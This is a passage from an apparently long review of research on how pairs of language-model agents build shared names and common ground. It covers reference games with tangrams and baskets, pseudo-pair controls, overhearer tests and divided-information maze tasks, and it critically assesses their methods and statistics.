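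| The same two, roles swapped | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| The same two, roles swapped | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

The researchers see no sign of common ground in the runs with reasoning, because accuracy did not climb steadily. That seems too strict, since a single basket changes accuracy by 8.3 points and a pair that starts with 11 baskets out of 12 has almost no room to improve. None of the three reasoning conditions ended anywhere near 76.6%, so the steady decline may partly result from running GPT-5.2 without reasoning, though it would take far more games to be sure.

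The mixed pairs did worse than the same-model pairs, as one would expect if shared training had been helping. But the pairs with Claude placed only a quarter to a third of the baskets correctly in the first round, before they had any history to build on, so their difficulties must have begun with the first descriptions, the pictures or the rules of the game.

### Tangrams: a rising score

A month later, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reported that pairs of models could improve after all. In its game, each of ten tangrams came up once in each of five blocks, and the partners swapped roles after every description. The matcher could only click on a figure, not write back, and both players then learned the director's intended figure and the matcher's choice. The model was GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting.

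Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and cut their messages from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs began at 56%, rose to 86% in the second block and reached 99% by the fourth. By the end, their descriptions of a figure overlapped from block to block about twice as much as people's did. Their messages barely shortened, from an average of 58 words to 56.

If two copies of GPT-5 had understood each other simply because they were copies, they should have done well from the first block. They did poorly at first, so something that happened during the game must have helped. The simplest explanation is the feedback, which links each description to a figure. The next director can reuse an old description, and the matcher can find it in its context window and pick the same figure. A pair that does this uses its shared history more than the basket pairs seemed to, but it could do so without either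 copy representing what the other believes.

Human–GPT-5 pairs improved much less, from 54% to about 70% in the last block, when their messages were about 30 words long. People and GPT-5 tended to describe the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions were likenesses such as "the ice skater". In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% were pure likenesses, and the rest relied at least partly on geometry.

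Jones and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt, which told GPT-5 to describe figures by what they resemble, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, messages in human–GPT-5 games were as short as those between people, but accuracy and overlap were still lower. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt used short, stable and accurate names, as human pairs do. For example, a description might begin as "leaping dancer" plus a list of limbs and triangles, and later shrink to "leaping dancer". The success of these pairs is less surprising because the researchers had adjusted the prompt by watching games between copies of GPT-5.

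They suggest that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures before they can build names together, and that two copies of a model have this from the start. If so, the copies still have to build names during the game, but their shared training makes this much easier, and results from same-model pairs will overstate how well the models build shared understanding.

Pairs of language models do not always improve at reference games that use tangrams. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human pairs' scores rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game, while the pairs of models did not form comparable conventions.

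### What the joint study settled

Members of the basket and tangram teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 five-round games with the baskets. Each game paired two copies of GPT-5.2 or two of GPT-5.5, then the newest model available to them. Half of the pairs got an implicit prompt modelled on the basket study, which asked for concise but informative messages. The other half got an explicit prompt modelled on the "humanlike" tangram prompt, which told them to keep descriptions as short as possible and to use only one or two words in later rounds. The explicit prompt also told the director that the partner was waiting while each message arrived at half a second per character, which gave the models a reason to be brief as well as an instruction.

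Under the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and neither figure fell much during the game. The explicit prompt cut the totals by 62.8% for GPT-5.2 and by 75.6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did best, and by the fifth round its directors needed only 32.7 words to refer to all 12 baskets, fewer than three words each, using names like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". Its lexical overlap had reached 1.00, with accuracy at 97.5%. GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy as its descriptions got shorter, and scored 92.5% in the last round. In the weaker games, a pair could keep using a label such as "dark round basket" that was too vague for such a crowded set.

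The two earlier studies therefore agreed on brevity, since GPT-5 did not shorten its tangram descriptions under the default prompt either. They disagreed about accuracy. In the joint study, accuracy was high in all four conditions, including the one with the same model and nearly the same prompt as in January. The joint study does not explain why accuracy no longer fell.

The most likely reason is that the researchers changed what the models could see. In the January games, they showed each round's baskets only during that round, because a person could not look back at them either. A person could still remember the baskets, though, while GPT-5.2 had only the old messages, with no pictures to connect them to. In June, the researchers kept a picture from every earlier round in the context, marked to show which baskets the matcher had placed correctly, so the basket that an old message called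 "the tall hamper" was still visible.

This may well explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated it, and the researchers also changed the wording of the prompts. The January prompts told GPT-5.2 that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although all 12 were the same. A model that took this literally had good reason to write new descriptions each round. The June prompts explained that the same baskets came back each round, and told directors to carry useful names forward. Both conditions included this instruction, so even the implicit prompt contained a hint to reuse names. The models' reuse of words is therefore less striking, but it is more surprising that they stayed wordy despite the hint.

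The effect of the instruction to be brief is also hard to isolate, because the prompts differed in other ways. The implicit prompt made the director list the baskets its partner might confuse with the target and encourage the matcher to confirm each choice, both of which probably add words. The explicit prompt asked for a casual style with slang and spelling mistakes. Zeng, Paige and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two whole prompts, so they cannot attribute the cuts of 62.8% and 75.6% to the instruction alone.

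### Training models to be brief

A prompt has to spell out the habit for each new task. Two groups have tried to build it into the model instead.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their training examples from the scripts of television series. They used software to find places where a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly, and made about 21,000 pairs of continuations from these, one better and one worse. For a later mention, the better continuation was the short form in the script, and the worse one repeated the long first mention. For a first mention, the long form was the better one, so that the model would not use shorthand before its partner could know what it meant. The model also learned to produce a special marker before mentioning something again.

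The trained models then played a game without pictures, in which the director had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name. GPT-4o-mini was the matcher. Models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed to shorten their messages and often made them longer. After training, Gemma-2-9B cut its messages by 26% over six repetitions, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama-3.1-8B cut its messages by 14%. Human directors got down to 17 characters, but that figure excludes more than a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought they had to. The training did not include this game, so the models had learned something that carried over to a new task.

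Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no examples of people shortening anything. They let a director model and a matcher model play reference games with four images. On every trial, the director, a version of Gemma-3-12B, produced four candidate messages, and the matcher guessed separately from each one. The training rule picks a winner:

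best message = the shortest candidate from which the matcher chose the right image

The director then learns to prefer this message to every candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess. Suppose it tries messages of 12, 9, 7 and 3 words, and only the 3-word message fails. It learns to prefer the 7-word message. Later in the game, when the matcher has seen the image and its earlier descriptions, the 3-word message may succeed and become the preferred one. The rule never compares a message with those from earlier rounds, so it doesn't directly reward shortening over time, but a director that learns when short messages work will still shorten its messages as the game goes on.

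People then played as matchers. In games with photographs, the trained director shortened its messages by 41% while accuracy rose by about 15%. With tangrams, it shortened them by 29% while accuracy rose by 27%. People also responded faster to its messages than to those of models without this training. The training had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded success alone, messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded brevity alone, accuracy for a GPT-5-mini matcher dropped almost to chance.

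These games are important evidence because the matchers were human. GPT-5's short names had worked much better with a copy of itself than with people. The short names in these games did work with people, so their success cannot be due to the director and matcher being the same model. But the test was narrow, because the matcher chose from only four images and could not ask a question or suggest a better name.

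### Whether an instructed or trained habit is grounding

The joint study's researchers argue that a short, reused name between people is evidence of a conceptual pact, but that a model which shortens its descriptions only when told to produces such names without the process behind them. The same objection could apply to training. Hua and colleagues write that their own models are not aware of the costs and benefits that lead people to be brief, and have only learned the patterns in the data better. A director that shortens its descriptions on a schedule will do so whether or not its partner still understands them.

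The opposite answer is that if understanding is a functional property, how a habit works matters more than where it came from. People also learn to say less to a partner who already knows what they mean, and nobody dismisses their conceptual pacts because the habit was learned. A director that uses three words because its partner has already understood the longer version is doing what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described, even if it learned to do so from a prompt or from thousands of simulated games. Vaduguru and colleagues have the better claim here, because in their games the brevity came from what a matcher could understand.

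The two answers partly address different questions. Games played under the explicit prompt are poor evidence of what models do without such instructions, but good evidence that GPT-5.5 pairs can coordinate on short names. To call this grounding, one would also want directors to shorten their descriptions only when the partner shows signs of having understood, and to return to fuller ones after a mistake.

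There is a little evidence that models adjust their descriptions according to whether the matcher understood. In the tangram games, Jones and colleagues found that directors reused more of a description if it had worked the last time than if it had failed. This held for people and for pairs of GPT-5, but under the default prompt there was no clear effect when GPT-5 directed a person. In the joint study, the explicit prompt allowed longer descriptions if the matcher kept getting a basket wrong, but average word counts don't show whether directors wrote longer descriptions at those times. Hua, Wang and Artzi did not train their models to return to fuller language when a listener is confused, and leave that to future work.

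## Controls that remove the partners' shared history

Two agents may use the same name for a tangram in every round only because each would have used that name with any partner. Researchers can check this by removing the partners' shared history while keeping the task, model and prompts the same. Any understanding the partners built through their messages should weaken when those messages are removed. If their wording still matches just as well, the match must come from something else, such as shared training or the look of the figures.

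According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies of language models compared agents' shared wording with people's, or one model's pairs with another's, without removing the partners' shared history. Their own study removes it by using pseudo-pairs.

### How to build a pseudo-pair

The human dialogues come from a reference game with 20 tangram pieces on a board, one of them highlighted for the director. After a correct choice, the players earn a point and swap roles. A wrong choice loses them two points, and the round continues. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play the same game. Agents can't click, so each piece had a two-letter tag, and the matcher chose a piece by giving its tag to the software. The director was not allowed to mention the tag, and the software ended the session if it did.

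The researchers then built each pseudo-pair from two real pairs, A and B:

1. They set aside rounds in which only one partner spoke. This removed 1,016 of the 3,288 human rounds, in which the matcher had clicked without a word, and 6 of the 905 agent rounds.
2. For each remaining round of pair A, they looked for a round of pair B with the same target, at most two places earlier or later in the session. They never relaxed these two conditions.
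3. They also wanted a similar number of turns and the same outcome, success or failure. If no round qualified, they dropped the limit on turns first and the matching outcome second.
4. Among the rounds left, they took the one with the smallest mismatch.

Under the strictest settings, the mismatch between two rounds with the same outcome depends on this sum:

mismatch = 1.5 × difference in round number + difference in total turns + difference in director's turns + difference in matcher's turns

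Suppose A's round came fourth and had one turn from each partner, while B's came fifth and had two turns from the director and one from the matcher. The mismatch is 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.5.

The rule for choosing pair B is odder. The software picked the partner pair with the highest total score over all matched rounds, but a high total can come from many matches or from poor ones. Step 2 limits how poor a match can be, and 82% of the agent matches and 42% of the human matches had exactly the same round number.

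Next, software finds the words and phrases that both speakers have used, and discards very common words and phrases with little content. It then groups near-equivalent phrases into what Wang and colleagues call a lexical core. Two phrases belong together if at least 60% of the content words found in either phrase appear in both. "Wide green crown" and "green crown" share two words out of three (67%), so they form one core. "Crown" alone shares only one of three with the longer phrase, so it stays separate.

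The main measure is then simple:

shared-turn ratio = turns containing at least one of the pair's lexical cores ÷ all turns

The researchers calculated it for each speaker in each round and compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs (rounds) | 42 (3,288) | 45 (905) |
| Pseudo-pairs (rounds) | 21 (204) | 20 (238) |
| Rounds won by real pairs | 99.8% | 95.0% |
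| Words per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Odds ratio, real to pseudo | 6.85 | 1.26 |
| 95% interval | 6.51 to 7.20 | 0.99 to 1.61 |
| Shared wordings per round, real | 0.21 | 5.7 |
| Shared wordings per round, pseudo | 0.07 | 3.4 |
| Times each piece was the target | 3.93 | 1.72 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In real human conversations, about one turn in five contained a shared core, which is odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 6.85 would mean that about one turn in 28 contained a shared core in pseudo-pairs. The published interval looks too narrow for a comparison with only 945 pseudo-pair turns. But the human result hardly depends on the interval, because 13 of the 21 pseudo-pairs shared no wording.

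Among the agents, the average ratio was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. An agent's wording overlapped with its partner's about as often as with that of a GPT-5 agent it had not been paired with. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated without forming conceptual pacts.

### The ceiling

The control shows that heavy overlap between two GPT-5 agents is not evidence of a pact, since agents with no shared history overlap just as heavily. The control is much weaker evidence that the agents had no pacts.

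Both averages are almost at the maximum, which is a problem for the comparison. A turn of 59 words is almost certain to contain at least one of the roughly 68 cores that a real agent pair shared. If two agents had settled on "the crown" as their own name for a piece, the name would add nothing to their score when the same turn also mentioned a wide rectangle and a notch, as any GPT-5 description of that piece might. Going by the averages, only about 43 of the 2,039 real turns and 9 of the 508 pseudo-pair turns lacked a shared core, so the comparison depends on about fifty turns. The averages are slightly higher for the pseudo-pairs, while the odds ratio, which comes from a fitted statistical model, leans towards the real pairs.

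A non-significant result also does not prove that history made no difference. The interval from 0.99 to 1.61 includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, but it also includes odds 61% higher in real pairs. To show that history made no difference, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand the largest difference they would count as none, and then find that the whole interval fell within that limit.

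Measures with more room to vary do separate the two groups somewhat. Real agent pairs had 5.7 shared wordings per round and pseudo-pairs 3.4, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for people. This is a crude comparison, because the real sessions were longer and gave repetitions more time to appear. Wang and colleagues also counted how often lexical cores occurred in each round, and divided by the count in that pair's busiest round:

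relative reuse = core occurrences in this round ÷ core occurrences in the pair's busiest round

Among agents, reuse was modestly higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs during the middle rounds. The paper therefore describes partner-specific grounding as emerging "marginally", a milder claim than its title. The gap was much larger among humans, where reuse in pseudo-pairs collapsed by round 15. Part of that collapse may only reflect how short the human pseudo-pairs were, since they averaged about ten rounds.

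The agents also had little shared history for the control to remove. All 45 sessions ended early because a director gave away a tag, so a given piece was the target only 1.72 times on average. In 525 of the 905 rounds (58%), the piece had not come up before in that session, so the partners could not yet have had a name for it. The same was true of only a quarter of the human rounds. A test of pacts would be better if it looked only at later mentions of a piece.

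All the agents were also copies of one model, and all saw the same sequence of 80 boards from a single human session, with different starting points. The agent pseudo-pairs therefore matched on the exact piece. Human pseudo-pairs matched only on its outline, so one speaker might be describing a red piece and the other a blue one, which removes some shared words. These differences tend to raise overlap in the agents' pseudo-pairs and lower it in the humans'. Of the three models tried, only GPT-5 could play properly. Llama 3.2 Vision could barely read the tags, and GPT-4o kept revealing them. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and pairing different models would make the method a fairer test for an effect of shared history.

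### Whether models have any reason to shorten

The agents might have written long descriptions only because they had no incentive to be brief, since producing extra words takes a model almost no effort. Vaduguru and colleagues' training experiments fit this explanation, because their director shortened its messages only when the reward took length into account.

Wang and colleagues accept that the lack of a penalty for long messages plausibly explains their length. They left out a penalty because the human players weren't told to be brief either, and because they wanted to see what the agents would do unprompted. But they argue that this can't explain the lack of partner-specific wording, because two agents could write 60 words each time and still come to favour their partner's 60 words over a stranger's.

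The reply is right in principle, but the two issues are hard to separate in these data because the length of the descriptions pushed the measure to its ceiling. If the agents had been briefer, the same test might have found a difference, or shown more clearly that there was none. The GPT-5.5 pairs that used fewer than three words per basket when told to be brief would be good subjects for this test.

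Saving effort doesn't fully explain why people shorten their descriptions either. *From partners to populations*, a study of how names spread between partners, cites a 1992 experiment by Hupet and Chantraine in which people repeatedly described the same items for someone who would only see the descriptions later. Shorter descriptions would have saved effort, yet theirs did not get shorter and sometimes grew. People seem to need signs that a partner has understood before they drop words. The GPT-5 directors had such signs, because the software showed them after every guess whether it was right. Even so, they cut their words by only 3.6% between the first and second mention of a piece, from 71.7 to 69.1, while people cut theirs by 47.3%, from 29.0 to 15.3. This contrast appears at the first repetition, so short sessions can't explain it. GPT-5.2 had been just as wordy in the January basket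 game.

### Models as overhearers

An experimenter can also give the partners' words to a listener who took no part in the conversation, as Schober and Clark did with their overhearers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. They used recordings from 2001 of ten pairs of students matching pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds. Nobody had published the recordings, so the models could not have been trained on them. A model read the transcript of a round and tried to pick out the ten pictures in the right order from a set of 13.

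The students had made no mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, all older models now, scored between 45.8% and 76.5% depending on the round and the pictures. The open models Qwen2.5-VL (in two sizes) and Pixtral-12B never passed 43%, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-4o. Schober and Clark's human overhearers reached about 80% in the first round and 90% by the fourth, but with different figures, so models and people can only be compared roughly.

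For shared history, the change in performance over rounds matters more than its level. Wang, Li and colleagues report no consistent improvement across all the models and starting points. But the three larger models did improve when they read from the first round onwards. In five of six cases, they gained a statistically significant 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points per round. The students' descriptions shrank by half or more over the same rounds, so these models probably got some help from what they had read earlier.

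The help depended on how much GPT-4o saw at once. When it received all four transcripts together, its accuracy in the later rounds fell by 14 to 26 points, and telling it the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. Showing it the description of one picture at a time raised its accuracy by 15.8 points for the dogs in the first round, but the gain for the baskets was too small to be reliable. Some of the errors therefore came from difficulty keeping track of a long conversation, and are weak evidence about whether a model can understand other people's names for things.

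These conversations were between humans, so the results concern how well a model can use common ground that other people built. The same method would work on conversations between agents. A fresh copy of the model could read only the last round of a game and try to identify the items. If it did as well as the real matcher, the names were clear without the earlier rounds. If it failed with the last round alone but succeeded with the whole transcript, understanding the names required knowing the history but not having taken part in it.

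### Codes between two different models

Tests on pseudo-pairs of identical agents don't show how much of the agents' success depends on shared weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) paired two models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver, on a task for which no ready-made words existed. The models were frozen, meaning their weights stayed fixed.

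The sender sees an object made of four letters from a set of eight, such as "zjvx", and must describe it with exactly 12 characters, each of them g or m. The receiver then picks the object from eight candidates, and both agents learn only whether the pick was right. From time to time, a program rewrites each agent's prompt. It gives a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, a sample of that agent's rounds and scores, asks for better instructions, and keeps them if they improve results. It never uses one agent's rounds to rewrite the other's prompt.

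With the rewritten prompts and no memory of earlier rounds, the pair identified 90.6% of objects it had not seen before. With the original prompts, it identified 33.3%. Chance is 12.5%, but 58.9% is a fairer baseline because a receiver can reach it without knowing the code. An object with a repeated letter produces a message with a repeated block, so the receiver can rule out many candidates from the repetition alone.

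Two models therefore don't need shared weights to agree on a code. However, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both prompts and may have given both the same obvious scheme. The scheme was indeed obvious, since it numbered the letters in the order the sender's instructions listed them and wrote the numbers in binary, with g for 0 and m for 1. But the receiver's instructions listed the letters in a different order, so numbering that list would have given the wrong table, and getting the right one into the receiver's prompt required evidence from play. When the agents had no memory of past rounds during the rewriting, the receiver's prompt advised against assuming any code, and the pair reached only 45.1%.

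A harder version of the game gives better evidence on this point. Its messages were too short to give each letter its own block, so the sender had to turn the whole object into one number. Anand and colleagues first had to change the training. They penalised the sender for using one message for two objects and let the receiver remember its successes for longer. Even with these changes, nine of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.8 produced only part of a code, averaging 14.1% on new objects, where chance was 5%. The tenth reached 87.8%. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the receiver's prompt while the sender kept its existing one. Different models played the two roles in these four runs, and all four succeeded, averaging 87.3%.

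When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the sender and GLM-5 the receiver, however, the sender failed to settle on a code in both attempts. The successful codes are closer to written protocols than to conceptual pacts, because they are written out in full in both prompts and a newcomer could use them after reading one of them. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule in the harder game, its accuracy rose from 6% to 96.8%.

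### Swapping the partner midway

A stronger design changes partners in the middle of the game and keeps everything else the same. *From partners to populations* (2021) is a model for this design. Its 92 participants, in groups of four, described the same four tangrams to each of the other three members of their group in turn, for 16 trials per partner. Participants saw a notice and a different avatar each time they changed partners.

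Three theories predict different description lengths after a change of partner. If speakers ignore who their partner is, their descriptions should stay short. If they keep a separate record for each partner, they should start again at full length every time. If they treat each partner as a sample of how people in general talk, they should lengthen their descriptions, but by less as they meet more people. The results matched the third prediction, with descriptions becoming longer at each change but the first description for each new partner being shorter than the first for the previous partner.

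Practice can't explain why descriptions got longer when people met a new partner, since they kept the practice they had. It might explain why later partners got shorter first descriptions. But members of a group came to use similar names, and these differed between groups, so people were carrying over particular words as well as skill. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, a 2025 study of 163 human pairs, offers a way to separate the two by comparing items that keep returning with control items. General practice should help with both kinds of item, while an agreed name should help only with those that return.

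Two pairs of agents could play several rounds with the same items and then exchange matchers. Each new matcher would have as much practice as the old one, but with a different director. Resetting one agent's context, as Yao and colleagues did in their bargaining game, removes the practice as well as the shared history. The experimenter could tell some directors about the exchange and leave others to find out.

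| Source of the pair's success | Director not told of the swap | Director told of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions anyone can follow, or practice | No change | No change |
| Names repeated from the context window | Short names, new mistakes | Short names, new mistakes |
| A pact with a particular partner | Short names, and mistakes until the director notices | Longer descriptions at first, few mistakes |

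Swapping partners can cause these mistakes only if the two pairs had chosen different names, which copies of one model may seldom do. Researchers would need to compare the names before the swap, and pairs made up of different models would be more informative. Researchers could also falsely tell some directors that their partner had changed. If those directors then wrote longer descriptions, they would be responding to what they had been told, since their actual history with the partner was unchanged.

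The matcher is also worth testing. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, listeners slowed down when their old partner used a new name for an object, as if the name must mean a different object, but they responded to the agreed name equally fast whether it came from the old partner or a new one. An agent that tracked who had agreed to which name might ask about a new name from its old partner but accept it from a stranger.

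Researchers can move a history from one agent to another, which they cannot do with people. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, using a simulated social network of 50 agents that mostly ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. When they gave one agent another's accumulated memories but kept its assigned personality, its measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. The study was not about how agents name things, but a reference game could use the same technique. A matcher would keep its model, prompt and place in the game but receive the memory of a matcher from another pair. Any new mistakes would then point to the loss of the history it shared with its partner.

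## Divided-information tasks: comparing a pair with one agent that knows everything

Reference games mostly test whether two agents can agree on names. In much real work they also have to combine facts, for example when one agent has read half the files in a software project and its partner has read the other half. Researchers can imitate this with a problem that one agent could solve alone. They divide the facts so that neither half is enough, give each agent one half, and let the two write to each other. They also give all the facts to a single agent, whose score is the full-information baseline. The difference is the collaboration gap:

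collaboration gap = full-information baseline − pair's score

If a single agent averages 0.9 out of 1 and a pair averages 0.6, the gap is 0.3. The single agent's score shows that the problem itself isn't too hard for the model, so the gap must have something to do with dividing the work.

### The split maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six text mazes. Each agent received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move before making it, and nobody told them how to describe positions. GPT-4.1 then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it against the maze. The program tried many ways of numbering the rows and columns and kept the one that gave the best result, so a pair was not penalised for using an unusual system.

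The score gives credit for partial progress:

score = (length of shortest route − steps still to go) ÷ length of shortest route

A pair that stops two steps from the goal on an eight-step route scores (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. The score falls below zero if the pair ends far enough from the goal.

Each model also solved mazes alone, either with the full map or with both half-hidden copies of it. With the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models did clearly worse with the two half-hidden maps, so merging the maps was hard for them even alone. Almost all did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The table shows results for some of these same-model pairs.

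| Model | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-5 had almost no gap. Its few failures came from the software misreading a route, and its performance dropped little even in ten-by-ten mazes. The large gaps in the lower half of the table come from older models and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

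Some of the low scores also have causes other than misunderstanding. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid but the grading software could not follow. Pairs also had to commit to one move at a time, while a single agent wrote out a whole route and could revise it before handing it in. Davidson and colleagues did not test a single agent moving one step at a time, which would have shown how much this rule lowers scores.

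Other failures were misunderstandings. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column and then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same cells in either order, so the agents had no early sign that they were talking about different cells.

The opening message made a large difference. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In a typical opening, o3 defined a coordinate system, gave their starting position, and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. When o3 came second, it partly copied its partner's style and planned just the next move instead of piecing together the whole map.

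Davidson and colleagues tested what they call relay inference, in which o3 began a game with a weaker model and was replaced after a few turns by another copy of that model. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only half the maze, so it could not have revealed the route. The copy that replaced o3 had only the text of the opening, so a clear coordinate system in the context window was apparently enough, regardless of which model had proposed it. When o3 instead joined a game that two weaker models had started, it helped less the longer they had already been talking.

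The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label transcripts from 53 combinations of agents. Each combination received a grounding score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, whether they shared and merged their maps, and how early they did so. The correlation between this score and success was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. Planning more than three moves ahead helped only when the agents had first done some grounding. The correlation may exist because better models are better at both grounding and mazes. The analysis adjusted for a rough ranking of the models, but it can't rule this out.

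### Sending probabilities instead of sentences

Free conversation often goes wrong, so limiting what agents can tell each other might work better. Shi, Hussing and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026) by having agents exchange either their preferred next move or a probability for each possible move.

A small example, based on one of theirs, shows why sharing probabilities could help. Alice and Bob each hold a card marked 0 or 1. Action A is correct unless both cards are 0, which happens 22% of the time, while each of the other three combinations happens 26% of the time. If Alice holds a 1, A is certainly correct. If she holds a 0, A is still correct 54% of the time (0.26 ÷ 0.48). She therefore recommends A whichever card she has, and Bob learns nothing. Bob also recommends A whichever card he has, so they choose A and are wrong 22% of the time.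 If Alice instead gives her probability that A is correct, Bob can work out her card from whether she says 100% or 54%, and he can always choose correctly.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves an agent rates at 70% are correct about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before every move, and one wrong move ended the game. When asked for probabilities instead of moves, GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly, and the other three models did about as well or worse.

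The researchers then trained a small neural network on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities before the partner saw them. This network used only the agent's own figures and the partner's previous message. After four rounds, every model's average success rate was at least twice as high with corrected messages as with uncorrected ones. The pairs still did far worse than small networks trained on such mazes.

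Much of the gain may have little to do with communication. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced the agent's message with an even split between down and right whenever the agent favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better after several rounds, which is weak evidence that the agents also used finer differences in probability.

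When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full written replies instead, they solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the full map. This is weaker evidence against ordinary conversation than it seems, because each agent received only its partner's latest message, while the agents in the 2025 study could reread the whole dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini pairs also finished only 1% of the mazes in that study, so the result for that model is not new.

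### Thirty-two tasks

A gap on mazes alone might come from models' trouble with grids. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) measured the gap on 32 tasks of three types. Spatial tasks include mazes and route planning, relational tasks involve family trees and other networks, and constraint tasks include seating plans, meeting schedules and logic puzzles. A single agent should be able to solve each task with all the facts but not with either half alone, and a program must be able to score the answer from 0 to 1. There must also be several ways to describe the facts, so that the agents have something to align.

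Their "collaboration tax" is the same subtraction, for a model M and a task T:

tax(M, T) = average score of M with all the facts − average score of two copies of M with half each

They averaged over 50 runs for every combination of model, task and condition. For mixed pairs, the first term is the stronger model's score when working alone. Five of the 11 models came from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o-mini. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The table gives averages across all 11 models.

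| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all the facts | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Collaboration gap | 0.322 | 0.200 | 0.129 |

On the spatial tasks, pairs scored 0.426 and a single agent that knew everything scored 0.748. The gap of 0.322 is 43% of the single agent's score. In the second row, a single agent received both halves of the information in the form a pair would have seen and had to merge them. This lowered the score by 0.049, to 0.699. The other 0.273, or 85% of the gap, appeared only when different agents held the two halves. The pattern was similar for the other two task types, so most of the loss does not come from the difficulty of merging two partial descriptions.

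The single-agent baseline on the spatial problems is rather low, though, at 0.748. Sun and colleagues point out that the gap between a pair and a single agent is a clean measure of coordination only if the single agent scores close to the maximum. Some of the weaker models struggled with the spatial problems even when one agent had all the information.

When working in pairs, all 11 models lost the largest share of their score on spatial tasks and the smallest on constraint tasks. The researchers report that the gap between solo and paired scores shrinks steadily as models become more capable. The weakest models lost about half their score, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.945 to 0.869. The general trend is believable, but the chart used to support it orders the models by the size of the gap, so it would show a steady decline however capable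 the models were.

For the mixed pairs, Sun and colleagues combined GPT-4.1-nano, which averaged 0.352 with its own copy, with each of three stronger models.

| Stronger model | With its own copy | With GPT-4.1-nano, stronger model first | With GPT-4.1-nano, nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
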